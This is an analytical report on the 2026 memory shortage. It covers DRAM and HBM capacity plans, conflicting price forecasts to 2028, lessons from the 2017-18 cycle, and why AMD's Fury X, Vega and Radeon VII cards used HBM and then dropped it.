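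SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company would put up the new buildings early but open their clean rooms in stages (정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*). With the buildings finished, SK hynix could respond faster to rising demand. It could also leave floors empty if demand fell, so an announced factory doesn't guarantee any particular number of wafers.

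Samsung's P5 plant should start operating around 2028, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). An AI model wrote that report, but the date matches the target Samsung set when it resumed construction in November 2025. Until P5 opens, Samsung's output growth has to come mostly from its existing sites, such as P4.

The dates for Micron's Idaho and Hiroshima sites come from Bajarin, writing in February 2026. Hetzscholdt's November report still gave mid-2027 for Idaho. Micron is spending $9.6 billion in Hiroshima. It only broke ground in New York in January 2026, so that site won't ease the current shortage.

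CXMT could add supply sooner than the big three. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that CXMT was moving quickly to more advanced processes with Chinese equipment and concentrating on high-capacity DDR5 and HBM. According to IDC, export restrictions limit which processes it can use. CXMT is also close to introducing the 4F² cell layout, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). In theory, a cell in this layout takes up a third less area than today's cells, without needing finer features. Micron says it studied the layout for 20 years and found no workable way to keep shrinking it.

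Makers rarely announce how much of a new factory is for HBM, since the same lines can make other DRAM. "AI memory" in Hiroshima presumably means mostly HBM. Across the industry, TrendForce forecasts that Samsung's and SK hynix's capacity for making HBM's vertical connections will grow by 160,000 wafers a month in 2027, while growth of 6–8% in total DRAM capacity would add 120,000 to 160,000. If the two companies use all of their new HBM capacity, HBM will take at least as many additional wafers as the whole industry adds that year. Any growth in conventional DRAM supply would then have to come from denser processes or wait until 2028.

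### What the forecasters expect

In July 2026, TrendForce still expected prices to rise throughout 2027. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports that it changed its forecast after some Chinese cloud companies planned to buy less server memory outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly bought that memory, but suppliers and buyers began to review their plans for 2027 and 2028. TrendForce now expects DRAM to remain scarce through 2027, then become easier to get as output keeps growing and server shipments grow more slowly. In its pessimistic scenario, server makers cut their orders further and use up their stocks, and prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

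Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, estimates that the Chinese reduction equals only about 1% of world DRAM demand. He still cut his forecast for the total price increase over the four quarters of 2027 from 27% to 9%, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026). He expects conventional DRAM to cost half as much in 2028 as in 2027. On 18 November, a week before it lowered its outlook, TrendForce gave quarterly forecasts that add up to an increase of 8–31% during 2027 (EconoTimes).

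Samsung said in October that the shortage would last until 2028 because new factories and machines take time, as 서 reports. TweakTown's *RAM shortages to last through 2028, Samsung and Micron reiterate* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest end date in both companies' forecasts. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has also named that year.

Market researchers also disagree with each other. TechInsights (2026) wrote in April that the gap between supply and demand would not close before late in the decade. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects it to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity grows, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*).

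| Forecaster | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | April 2026 | no end before late in the decade |
| IDC | June 2026 | shortage beyond 2027 in key segments |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | much smaller gap in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 |
| Samsung and Micron | October 2026 | shortage through at least 2028 |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | demand above supply through 2030 |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | stable prices from about mid-2027 |
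| TrendForce | November 2026 | flat prices in late 2027, falling from early 2028 |
| GF Securities | November 2026 | flat prices from the third quarter of 2027, half the price in 2028 |

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron know their own orders and construction plans best, but they benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign five-year agreements. TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers of memory, so it has less reason to favour high or low prices. GF Securities writes for investors and remains positive about the three makers even though it expects prices to halve.

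TrendForce has been wrong about this shortage before. In September 2025, it expected contract prices to peak late that year and decline from early 2026 as new processes added capacity. By February, its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) put the first-quarter increase at 90–95%. The company's reasoning about supply was sensible, but it had badly underestimated how much server memory cloud companies would buy. The 2028 forecast also relies on slower growth in server demand, so it could be wrong for the same reason.

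*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's view with that of the makers. The two views are partly compatible, because a maker can be sold out while prices fall. SK hynix says that its DRAM and HBM are practically sold out through 2029, but 서 reports that this includes agreements still under discussion. Signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Many agreements also let prices follow the market within limits, so customers could pay less in 2028 for memory they reserved in 2026.

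### Can prices level off while HBM takes more wafers?

TrendForce expects HBM to use 30% of the big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2027, up from 22% a year earlier. Zafar reports in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* that TrendForce expects NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra to drive HBM demand that year. This seems at first inconsistent with conventional DRAM prices that stop rising.

Denser processes could more than make up for the 3–5% of wafers that conventional DRAM would lose in 2027. If makers moved a quarter of their conventional lines to a process with 30% more bits per wafer, the supply of conventional DRAM would grow by about 2–4%.

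TrendForce's revenue forecast leads to a similar result. The company expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1,153 billion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). The midpoints of its quarterly price forecasts, with no increase in the second half, imply that conventional DRAM will cost about 43% more on average than in 2026. HBM will cost 121% more. With HBM at 13% of all bits, total bit shipments would have to grow by about 9% to produce that revenue, and shipments of conventional DRAM by about 4%.

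For prices to level off, buyers must therefore want only slightly more conventional DRAM at late-2027 prices than they want now. That is possible because PC and phone makers are selling fewer devices and have little room to pay more. Memory could still be scarce at that point. Prices can stop rising at more than five times their 2025 level because many buyers have given up on buying, and TrendForce still describes the 2027 DRAM market as tight.

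HBM's share of DRAM wafers may also fall short of 30%. Samsung and SK hynix plan a combined HBM capacity of 540,000 wafers a month, and Micron has about 100,000. Together that is 640,000, or 30% of an industry total of 2.14 million (today's 2 million plus 7%). HBM would therefore reach 30% only if nearly all of this capacity were in use. If a tenth of it came late, as Samsung's 2026 expansion apparently did, HBM would take about 27%, and conventional DRAM would have about 4% more wafers than if HBM took 30%.

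### How the 2017–18 boom ended

DRAM prices rose by about 90% in the boom of 2017–18, according to Bajarin. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip that cost $27.50 in October 2026 rose from $2.90 in mid-2016 to $8.19 in September 2018. By July 2019 it had fallen 64%, to $2.94. SK hynix's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from 57% in the third quarter of 2018 to 3% in the last quarter of 2019.

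Cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed and stopped ordering while they used up their stocks, just as the production lines that makers had ordered during the boom came into use. It was reasonable for each maker to expand when prices were high, but together they added too much capacity. Once a factory is finished, its owner earns more by running it than by leaving it idle, as long as the price covers the cost of each additional wafer.

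Supply doesn't have to outgrow demand by much for prices to fall sharply. With a price elasticity of 0.3, supply that grows 10 percentage points faster than demand lowers the price by about 27%. GF Securities expects the price to halve in 2028. For that to happen, supply would have to outgrow demand by about 23%, or by 11% if the elasticity is 0.15. A year of weak server demand and several new factories could produce a gap of that size.

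The timing would also fit the earlier pattern. Prices began to surge in late 2025, and factories approved in response should start production about two years later. In July 2026, investors were already worried about a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

In February, Bajarin listed three signs that a memory cycle has peaked: very low inventories, the fastest year-on-year price growth, and a turn in share prices. None had appeared by then, and he expected profits to keep growing until at least the end of 2027. TrendForce's figures now put contract prices at 5 to 5.7 times the previous year's level in the third quarter of 2026 and 3.8 to 4.4 times in the fourth, so year-on-year growth has probably peaked. Banks were cutting price targets for memory shares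 in November, and investors were talking of a "2028 earnings cliff", according to 金融界's *广发证券下修明年DRAM涨价幅度预测，但仍看多三大原厂* (2026). These signs came earlier than Bajarin expected, though profits can keep growing after price growth slows.

### Could long-term agreements prevent another glut?

IDC argues that memory is "no longer a cyclical commodity", because each new AI service adds to demand that doesn't go away between seasons. Long-term agreements partly support that argument, since a customer who has to pay for a fixed volume can't stop ordering as suddenly as cloud companies did in 2018. TechInsights expects the agreements to make prices less volatile. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, expected them to slow the rise in server memory prices in the third quarter of 2026.

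A maker that expands only as much as its contracts require is also less likely to have idle production lines. By November, Micron had signed 26 agreements, up from 16 in June, covering 35% of its revenue through 2030, according to Hetzscholdt.

But in a glut, prices would fall faster for buyers without an agreement. Suppose supply is 10% too high and half of it is under contract. The other half of the market then has to absorb 20% more memory, and at an elasticity of 0.3 its price falls by about 45%, compared with 27% if no supply were under contract. The main beneficiaries would be consumer module makers and small PC brands, which the shortage hurts most.

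Long-term contracts also can't guarantee that customers will need the memory. A customer with too much can stockpile what it receives and order only the minimum for a long time, and one that runs out of money can't pay. CXMT's expansion doesn't depend on its rivals' contracts. People in the industry also argued in 2018 that cloud demand had made memory less cyclical. Long-term agreements will probably make the next downturn slower and less severe for the big makers, but they are unlikely to prevent one.

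### Financing and the demand for AI servers

The shortage could ease without cloud companies cutting their spending. TrendForce expects the largest ones to increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. Most of the memory they buy goes into new servers, so if they installed as many servers in 2028 as in 2027, their orders would hardly grow while new factories kept adding output.

A few buyers account for much of the market. 第一财经 reports that Morgan Stanley expects global cloud capital spending to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half going to memory. That is at least $600 billion, or 38% of the $1,572 billion that TrendForce forecasts for DRAM and flash memory combined. A 10% cut by cloud companies would reduce total memory spending by about 4%.

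The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026 makes such cuts more likely. By 22 November, NVIDIA's shares were about 37% below their high for the year, according to Hetzscholdt. Neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI accelerators, depend more on loans and investors than the largest cloud companies, which can pay for many of their data centres from profits. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA may change how it helps to finance neoclouds. Delays cost money too, because companies have to pay for servers before earning revenue from them. 서 cites a warning from Elon Musk that late data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in additional working capital.

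Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip business, played down this risk in November, saying that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the total market. If he meant the memory market, 8% is a lot when demand responds so little to price. If half of that demand disappeared and no other buyers replaced it, prices would fall by about 13% at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 24% at 0.15. For now, other buyers do replace lost demand, as they did after the Chinese cuts, but they might not once supply is close to demand.

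Politics could also reduce demand. TrendForce says the result of the US midterm elections could slow data-centre construction, and it also points to new US export rules. These rules limit the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and require chip manufacturers to obtain licences for some advanced chips designed by Chinese firms. If the rules reduce the number of accelerators installed in Asia, fewer servers there would need DRAM.

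### Software that needs less memory

Shares in memory makers fell in March 2026 after Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation. The cache holds long lists of numbers, usually 16 bits each. TurboQuant randomly rotates each list to spread the information evenly across its numbers, then rounds each number to one of a few levels. An extra bit per number corrects the errors that rounding would cause when the model compares lists. TurboQuant's developers found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5.

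The method shrinks only the cache, not the model's weights. Suppose a Rubin GPU with 288 GB of memory holds 70 GB of weights and uses the remaining 218 GB for the cache. At 3.5 bits per number instead of 16, the same conversations need 48 GB of cache, so total memory use falls by 59%, to 118 GB. Many companies already store the cache at 8 bits, and if theirs filled the same 218 GB, the total would fall by about 43%.

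An AI company would be more likely to use the memory freed by compression for longer conversations or more users than to buy fewer accelerators. Compression would also make each user cheaper to serve, which could attract more users. So far, it hasn't noticeably reduced demand, and TrendForce forecast a further price increase of 58–63% for the quarter after the announcement.

Other changes in AI systems increase the need for memory. TechInsights reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, need more CPUs. Servers are moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for each GPU, and every CPU needs its own DDR5 or LPDDR5 memory. Demand forecasts also leave out most humanoid robots and other machines that run AI models on board. Compression could end the shortage early if the number of AI users stopped growing, but probably not while companies have more requests than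 their accelerators can handle.

### What would a normal market look like?

In a normal market, a small buyer can get DRAM at the quoted price without signing a multi-year contract. The spot price is close to or below the contract price, and prices gradually fall as newer manufacturing processes make each bit cheaper. By late November 2026, spot prices had started to fall, but the common DDR5 chip still cost $60.33 on the spot market, 16% more than its October contract price. The DDR4 chip cost 55% more than its contract price.

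GF Securities gives three scenarios for 2028. The table compares them with the average 2025 price of conventional DRAM, about $3 per gigabyte, and uses an assumed production cost of $2 per gigabyte. That cost is a rough estimate based on Micron's recent gross margin of about 87% and an average price of around $14 per gigabyte.

| Scenario | Price per GB | Compared with 2025 | DRAM for a PC with 32 GB | Gross margin |
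|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $16 | 5.3 times | $512 | 88% |
| 2028, strong demand | $12 | 4 times | $384 | 83% |
| 2028, base case | $8 | 2.7 times | $256 | 75% |
| 2028, weak demand | $4 | 1.3 times | $128 | 50% |

Only the forecast's weak-demand scenario comes close to the return to "pre-AI pricing" that TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* describes as possible. At $8 per gigabyte, memory would cost half as much as in 2027, but makers would still have a higher gross margin than at the peak of the 2018 boom, when Micron's reached 61%.

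Past prices suggest that about $4 per gigabyte would be normal, since a gross margin of 50% has usually been enough for makers to keep investing. Normal prices may be somewhat higher this time. TechInsights expects long-run operating margins to settle above the average of earlier cycles, and the price floors in long-term agreements also suggest higher prices. A floor that guarantees a 65% gross margin would be about $5.70 per gigabyte at the same production cost. The base-case price for 2028 would still be above that floor. In the weak-demand scenario, the market price would fall below it, and customers with such agreements would pay more than other buyers.

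## Why did consumer graphics cards use HBM and then give it up?

AMD put HBM into its fastest consumer cards from 2015 to 2019 because it offered more bandwidth than GDDR5 and used less power and board space. But HBM cost much more per gigabyte, and the extra bandwidth didn't make AMD's cards faster than NVIDIA's. Faster GDDR and large caches inside the graphics processor later gave games enough bandwidth without HBM.

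NVIDIA used HBM almost entirely in servers and workstations. Its only Titan card with HBM, the Titan V, cost $2,999. The table compares the HBM cards with the closest GDDR cards of the time.

| Card | Launch | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | GDDR card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon R9 Fury X | June 2015 | 4 GB | 512 GB/s | $649 | GTX 980 Ti: 6 GB, 336 GB/s, $649 |
| Radeon RX Vega 64 | August 2017 | 8 GB | 484 GB/s | $499 | GTX 1080: 8 GB, 320 GB/s, $499 |
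| Radeon RX Vega 56 | August 2017 | 8 GB | 410 GB/s | $399 | GTX 1070: 8 GB, 256 GB/s, $379 |
| Titan V | December 2017 | 12 GB | 653 GB/s | $2,999 | Titan Xp: 12 GB, 547 GB/s, $1,299 |
| Radeon VII | February 2019 | 16 GB | 1,024 GB/s | $699 | RTX 2080: 8 GB, 448 GB/s, $699 |

### What AMD hoped to gain

By 2015, high-end cards had used GDDR5 for almost seven years, and making it much faster would have taken too much power. AMD estimated that memory already used 15–20% of the 250 watts drawn by its previous flagship, the R9 290X. *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory* (Smith, 2015) reports AMD's efficiency figures as 10.66 GB/s per watt for GDDR5 and more than 35 GB/s per watt for HBM. At those rates, the R9 290X needed about 30 watts for its 320 GB/s, while the Fury X, with HBM, needed about 15 watts for 512 GB/s.

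AMD estimated that HBM saved 20–30 watts. A graphics card has a fixed power limit, so the processor can use whatever power the memory saves. But the Fury X used 275 watts, so the saving was only about a tenth of the total.

HBM also saved a lot of space. One gigabyte of GDDR5 on the R9 290X covered 672 square millimetres of the circuit board, while an HBM stack of the same capacity covered 35. The Fury X's board was three inches shorter as a result, and AMD used the same processor in a very small card, the R9 Nano. The processor's connections to the memory also took up less room, which helped because the Fury X's processor was already as large as TSMC could make it.

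AMD expected HBM to get cheaper as production grew. It planned to use HBM in less expensive cards, and eventually in PC processors with built-in graphics, which needed more memory bandwidth. But its cheapest desktop card with HBM, the Vega 56, still cost $399 at launch.

### The Fury X and the 4 GB limit

A first-generation HBM stack held only 1 GB, in four dies of 2 gigabits each. The Fury X had four stacks, for a total of 4 GB. To reach 8 GB with eight stacks, AMD would have had to connect 8,192 data wires instead of 4,096 and use a larger interposer. The interposer was already 1,011 square millimetres, nearly twice the size of the processor.

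AMD's new flagship therefore had less memory than the GTX 980 Ti. It also had half as much as AMD's own R9 390X, which TechSpot lists with 8 GB of GDDR5. AnandTech's *The AMD Radeon R9 Fury X Review* (2015) lists the 390X at $429. Makers of GDDR cards can add capacity more easily, by using denser chips or putting chips on both sides of the board.

AnandTech could make the Fury X run out of memory only at settings that were also too demanding for the GTX 980 Ti. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, the Fury X averaged 21.7 frames per second and the GTX 980 Ti averaged 26.2. In the slowest moments, the Fury X dropped to 6 frames per second because it had to fetch data from the PC's main memory, while the GTX 980 Ti stayed at about 18. AnandTech concluded that 4 GB was just enough for 2015 but would be too little within two years. AMD had assigned two engineers to make better use of the limited memory.

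In ordinary use, the two cards were almost equally fast. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon R9 Fury X 4GB Review* found the GTX 980 Ti slightly ahead at 2560 × 1440 and the Fury X ahead at 4K (3840 × 2160). The Fury X had 52% more bandwidth, so bandwidth can't have been the main limit on its speed. It did best at 4K, where games also need the most memory.

### Why Vega was late and expensive

The second generation, HBM2, raised the capacity of a four-die stack to 4 GB. The Vega cards needed only two stacks for 8 GB, as much as their NVIDIA rivals had. But the memory on the Vega 64 ran at 1.89 Gbit/s per wire instead of the 2 Gbit/s AMD had aimed for, so the new flagship had slightly less bandwidth than the Fury X.

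HBM2 was also scarce. Shilov (2017), in *SK Hynix*, reports that Samsung was the only company shipping it in volume when the Vega cards came out. SK hynix, which had developed HBM with AMD, was still preparing for volume production. One of its executives said customers would pay up to 2.5 times as much for HBM2 as for the first generation. If that meant the price per stack, HBM2 cost less per gigabyte, because each stack held four times as much.

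AMD had promised Vega for the first half of 2017, but the gaming cards didn't arrive until August. PCGamesN's *AMD RX Vega 56 review* blames HBM2 for much of the delay and the high price. According to AnandTech, the US shop Newegg sold all its Vega 64 cards in under 15 minutes. Cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards that summer, and cards with GDDR5 were hard to find too, so the quick sellout isn't good evidence of an HBM2 shortage.

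The best-known cost estimate comes from Fudzilla's *Vega HBM 2 8GB memory stack costs $160* (2017). Unnamed industry insiders put the price of a 4 GB stack at about $80, or $160 for the two stacks on a Vega card, and said that the same amount of GDDR5 normally cost "a few times less". Fudzilla called the $80 a rough guideline because each customer negotiated its own price. If GDDR5 cost a third as much, HBM2 added about $107 to each card's cost.

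At $160, the memory alone would have cost 32% of the Vega 64's launch price and 40% of the Vega 56's. AMD, the card maker and the shop had to cover all their other costs from the rest. By the same estimate, the 16 GB of HBM2 on NVIDIA's Tesla P100, a server accelerator, cost $320, only about 5% of the card's price of roughly $6,000.

The interposer and assembly added further costs, which AMD wouldn't discuss when it launched the Fury X. An interposer is cheaper than a processor of the same size because it has wiring but no transistors and can be made on old equipment. But the Fury X's interposer was so large that only about 50 would fit on a 30-centimetre wafer. If a finished wafer cost $1,000 (an assumed price), each interposer would cost about $20 before any losses. Vega's interposer was probably cheaper because it held only two memory stacks and a smaller processor.

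Several companies made and assembled Vega's parts. A teardown by System Plus Consulting found that GlobalFoundries made the processor and probably the interposer (3D InCites, 2017). Samsung supplied the memory, and the Taiwanese firm ASE assembled the package, with Amkor as a second source.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon RX Vega 56 8GB Review* reports that the finished packages came in three versions. In some, a moulded material filled the space around the chips. In those without it, the memory sat 40 micrometres lower. Some card makers had to change how they attached their coolers, which delayed their cards. GDDR chips sit on the board away from the processor, so a small difference in their height doesn't affect how well the cooler fits the processor.

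### Could Vega have used GDDR?

PCGamesN argues that Vega would have been cheaper and arrived much sooner with GDDR5 or its faster variant, GDDR5X. GDDR5X could provide enough bandwidth, since NVIDIA's Titan Xp used it to reach 547 GB/s in the same year, more than either Vega card.

The drawback of GDDR5 would have been its power use. By AMD's efficiency figures, 484 GB/s takes about 45 watts with GDDR5 and 14 watts with HBM. The Vega 64 was already rated at 295 watts, and HotHardware's *Radeon RX Vega 64 And RX Vega 56 Review* found it about as fast as the GTX 1080 but louder and more power-hungry. Another 30 watts would have made both problems worse, unless AMD had slowed the processor.

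AMD also couldn't afford to develop as many different chips as NVIDIA, so it used the same Vega processor in its best gaming, workstation and server cards. HBM2 was easier to justify in the workstation and server cards, which sold for more. TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon RX Vega 56 8 GB Review* suggests that AMD could have built its $399 gaming card around a larger version of its cheaper Polaris processor, with GDDR5 instead of HBM2.

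PC Perspective's *AMD a little too far ahead of the curve again* (December 2017) concluded that being first with HBM had hurt AMD. NVIDIA and Intel were using HBM2 in expensive computing products and benefiting from what manufacturers had learned by making the first generation.

### Two server chips sold to consumers

The Titan V used the processor from the Tesla V100, an accelerator that cost about $10,000. *NVIDIA Announces "NVIDIA Titan V" Video Card* (Smith and Oh, 2017) describes the Titan V as a way to sell chips that weren't good enough for the V100. NVIDIA disabled one of the four memory sections, which left 12 GB. The card could run games, but NVIDIA sold it mainly for AI work.

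The Titan V had 19% more bandwidth than the Titan Xp and cost 2.3 times as much. That price was easily high enough to cover the HBM. At Fudzilla's figure of $80 per stack, the card's three stacks would have cost $240, or 8% of its price.

The Radeon VII also began as a server product. AnandTech (2019) describes it as essentially an MI50, one of AMD's server accelerators, with some features cut back. A newer manufacturing process had made the processor much smaller, leaving room for two more HBM stacks beside it. The four stacks, running at 2 Gbit/s per wire, gave the card 16 GB of memory and 1,024 GB/s of bandwidth.

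The RTX 2080 cost the same and had less than half that bandwidth, yet Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon VII 16GB Review* found it slightly faster than the Radeon VII. HEXUS noted that most games fitted into the 8 GB usual on other high-end cards, so gamers often had little use for the Radeon VII's other 8 GB. At the 2017 estimate, its four stacks of HBM2 would have cost $320, or 46% of the card's price, though HBM2 may have become cheaper by the time the card launched.

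AMD could sell such a card to gamers mainly because NVIDIA had raised its own prices. In July 2019, AMD launched the RX 5700 XT, which came close to the Radeon VII's speed in games. It had 8 GB of GDDR6 with 448 GB/s of bandwidth and cost $399. AMD hasn't released a desktop gaming card with HBM since the Radeon VII.

### How GDDR6 and large caches replaced HBM

GDDR6 roughly doubled the speed of each memory chip. The fastest cards of 2015 ran GDDR5 at about 7 Gbit/s per wire, and by 2017 SK hynix listed GDDR6 chips at 12 and 14 Gbit/s. A 32-bit chip at 14 Gbit/s delivers 56 GB/s, so the RX 5700 XT reaches 448 GB/s with eight chips. The GTX 980 Ti used twelve GDDR5 chips to reach 336 GB/s.

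The other change was inside the processor. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of data the processor has used recently. When the processor needs the same data again, it can read the copy instead of going to the graphics memory. The share of requests that the cache can answer is called the hit rate:

memory bandwidth needed = bandwidth the processor requests × (1 − hit rate)

The table shows how many GDDR6 chips a processor would need to get 1,024 GB/s, the Radeon VII's maximum memory bandwidth, if each chip ran at 16 Gbit/s per wire and so delivered 64 GB/s.

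| Cache hit rate | Memory bandwidth needed | GDDR6 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 GB/s | 16 |
| 25% | 768 GB/s | 12 |
| 50% | 512 GB/s | 8 |
| 75% | 256 GB/s | 4 |

AMD had been enlarging its caches for years, from 1 MB in the R9 290X to 2 MB in the Fury X and 4 MB in Vega. In late 2020, its RDNA 2 generation added another cache of up to 128 MB. AMD reported that this cache served an average of 58% of memory requests in 4K games. At that rate, eight GDDR6 chips with 512 GB/s of bandwidth can support about 1,220 GB/s of requests, more than the Radeon VII's four HBM2 stacks could. The RDNA 2-based RX 6800 XT had the same launch price and memory bandwidth as the Fury X but four times the memory.

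The calculation is simplified because the hit rate varies from moment to moment, and a game can slow down when many requests miss the cache at once. The hit rate also depends on the resolution. A 4K image at four bytes per pixel takes up 33 MB, compared with 8 MB at 1920 × 1080, and a game works with several such images while it draws a frame. A 128 MB cache can hold much of the data that the processor reads and rewrites most often, while a 4 MB cache is too small to do so.

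A large cache takes up a lot of space on the chip. At six transistors per bit, 128 MB needs about 6.4 billion transistors, half as many as the whole Vega processor. AMD could fit a cache this large because newer manufacturing processes put far more transistors into the same area. NVIDIA followed in 2022, when it gave the RTX 4090 a 72 MB cache, up from 6 MB in the RTX 3090.

A 128 MB cache helps AI accelerators much less, because it holds only 0.2% of a language model with 70 GB of weights.

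### Which of the reasons still apply?

The capacity limit is gone, since a single twelve-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 GB, more than all the memory on an RTX 5090. HBM now has three large suppliers, and packaging companies have had years of practice with interposers. The difficulties with Vega's package heights and the missed speed target arose because the technology was new, so they are little evidence of what a card with HBM would be like today.

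HBM still costs more than GDDR because it needs stacked chips and a more complicated package. That added cost is harder to absorb in a gaming card, which sells for much less than a server accelerator. Most games also still don't need the extra bandwidth. GDDR has kept improving, and the RTX 5090's GDDR7 provides 75% more bandwidth than the Radeon VII's HBM2.

GDDR also makes it easier to sell a card with different amounts of memory, such as the RTX 5060 Ti with 8 or 16 GB. HBM capacity is fixed earlier, when the processor and memory are joined in one package.

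Competition from servers has become a much bigger obstacle. In 2017, Vega already needed the same type of memory as NVIDIA's P100 and V100, and NVIDIA was selling V100s as fast as it could make them. HBM production grew enormously, as AMD predicted, but AI companies bought the additional output. Fudzilla's estimate for Vega works out to $20 per gigabyte. TrendForce's average HBM price is about $14 per gigabyte for 2026, and its forecast for 2027 is about $31.

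## What would have to change for HBM to return to consumer graphics cards?

HBM would have to cost little more than GDDR7, and AMD, NVIDIA or Intel would have to design a consumer graphics processor for it. Both are unlikely before about 2030. A collapse in AI demand would make HBM cheaper, but also GDDR7. Faster GDDR7 can also provide most of the bandwidth a consumer card could use.

### Who needs more bandwidth?

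One HBM4 stack could replace all sixteen GDDR7 chips of an RTX 5090 and provide 2,048 GB/s of bandwidth instead of 1,792 GB/s, but most games probably wouldn't run much faster. In 2019, the Radeon VII had more than twice the bandwidth of the competing NVIDIA card but was slightly slower. Graphics processors have since gained large caches, which reduce their need for memory bandwidth. More bandwidth would help most at 4K and above.

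Cheaper cards are more likely to run out of memory capacity. When a game's data doesn't fit in the card's memory, the card must fetch some of it from the PC's main memory through a slot that carries about 64 GB/s at best. Faster graphics memory wouldn't speed up these transfers, because the slot is the bottleneck. Another 8 GB of GDDR7 would let the card hold more of the data, and would have cost $80–100 at July's prices.

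People who run language models at home need both memory capacity and bandwidth. Suppose a model and its key-value cache take up 34 GB. An RTX 5090 holds 32 GB, so the PC's processor has to handle the other 2 GB from main memory, which it reads at 96 GB/s with two channels of DDR5-6000. The table shows the best possible speed if reading from memory is the only limit.

| Memory | Time per token | Tokens per second |
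|---|---|---|
| 32 GB of GDDR7, plus 2 GB in main memory | 38.7 ms | 26 |
| 48 GB of GDDR7 at the same speed | 19.0 ms | 53 |
| 36 GB of HBM4 | 16.6 ms | 60 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting the whole model on the card, which is also possible with GDDR7. NVIDIA could build the 48 GB version by replacing the RTX 5090's 2 GB chips with 3 GB ones. Many newer models also use only part of their weights for each token, which makes capacity even more important relative to bandwidth.

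HBM would make more difference on a mid-priced card. With a language model that takes up 15 GB, the RTX 5070 Ti's memory bandwidth of 896 GB/s allows about 60 tokens per second, and one HBM4 stack would allow about 137. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers would finish in less than half the time, though both speeds are faster than people read.

### What would the memory cost?

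HBM comes in fixed sizes. With the dies now in production, an eight-layer stack holds 24 GB and a twelve-layer stack holds 36 GB. The comparison below therefore sets a 24 GB GDDR7 card against one eight-layer stack, and a 32 GB card against one twelve-layer stack. It uses these assumptions:

- **GDDR7 now:** A 3 GB chip costs $60–70 and a 2 GB chip $20–25, the prices reported in July 2026. The 24 GB card has eight 3 GB chips, and the 32 GB card has sixteen 2 GB chips.
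- **HBM now:** A new customer pays TrendForce's forecast contract prices for 2027, which are $18–20 per gigabyte for HBM3E and $24–44 for HBM4.
- **After a glut:** GDDR7 costs $2.50–4 per gigabyte. The low end is the price that TechSpot found before the shortage, and the high end is GF Securities' price for conventional DRAM if demand is weak in 2028. HBM costs three times as much, so that a wafer of either earns the same.
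- **Packaging:** The interposer and assembly cost $50–100 per card.
- **Yield:** 97% of the finished packages work, and each failure wastes a $200 processor as well as the memory.

Chip companies don't publish what they pay for packaging or how many packages fail, so the last two are guesses. The cost of using HBM is then

cost of HBM = (stack + packaging + processor) ÷ yield − processor

| | 24 GB card | 32 GB card (36 GB with HBM) |
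|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 now | $480–560 | $320–400 |
| HBM3E now | $510–600 | $740–850 |
| HBM4 now | $650–1,200 | $950–1,740 |
| GDDR7 after a glut | $60–100 | $80–130 |
| HBM after a glut | $240–410 | $340–550 |

The 24 GB GDDR7 card costs more than the 32 GB one because 3 GB chips are so expensive. The price of these chips is uncertain because TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s RTX 50 Super Refresh Faces Launch Uncertainty* (2026) attributes it to unnamed sources of the site VideoCardz. A 24 GB card with twelve 2 GB chips would need only $240–300 of memory, though its processor would need a wider memory interface.

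That cheaper option may not last. Uko (2026) reports that Micron is discontinuing its 2 GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs and switching to 3 GB chips, reportedly for AI products. Samsung and SK hynix still lead the market for 2 GB chips. But DRAMeXchange found that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 had created less demand for GDDR7 than expected, so the premium for 3 GB chips could shrink.

Most reported HBM4 prices fall within TrendForce's range. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's estimate that a 36 GB stack will go from $600 to $1,300, or $36 per gigabyte. Samsung's opening offers for 2027 were in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, which is roughly the same price, according to *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (快科技, 2026). TrendForce reports that the bank Bernstein expects $53 per gigabyte, which would put the 24 GB stack alone at almost $1,300.

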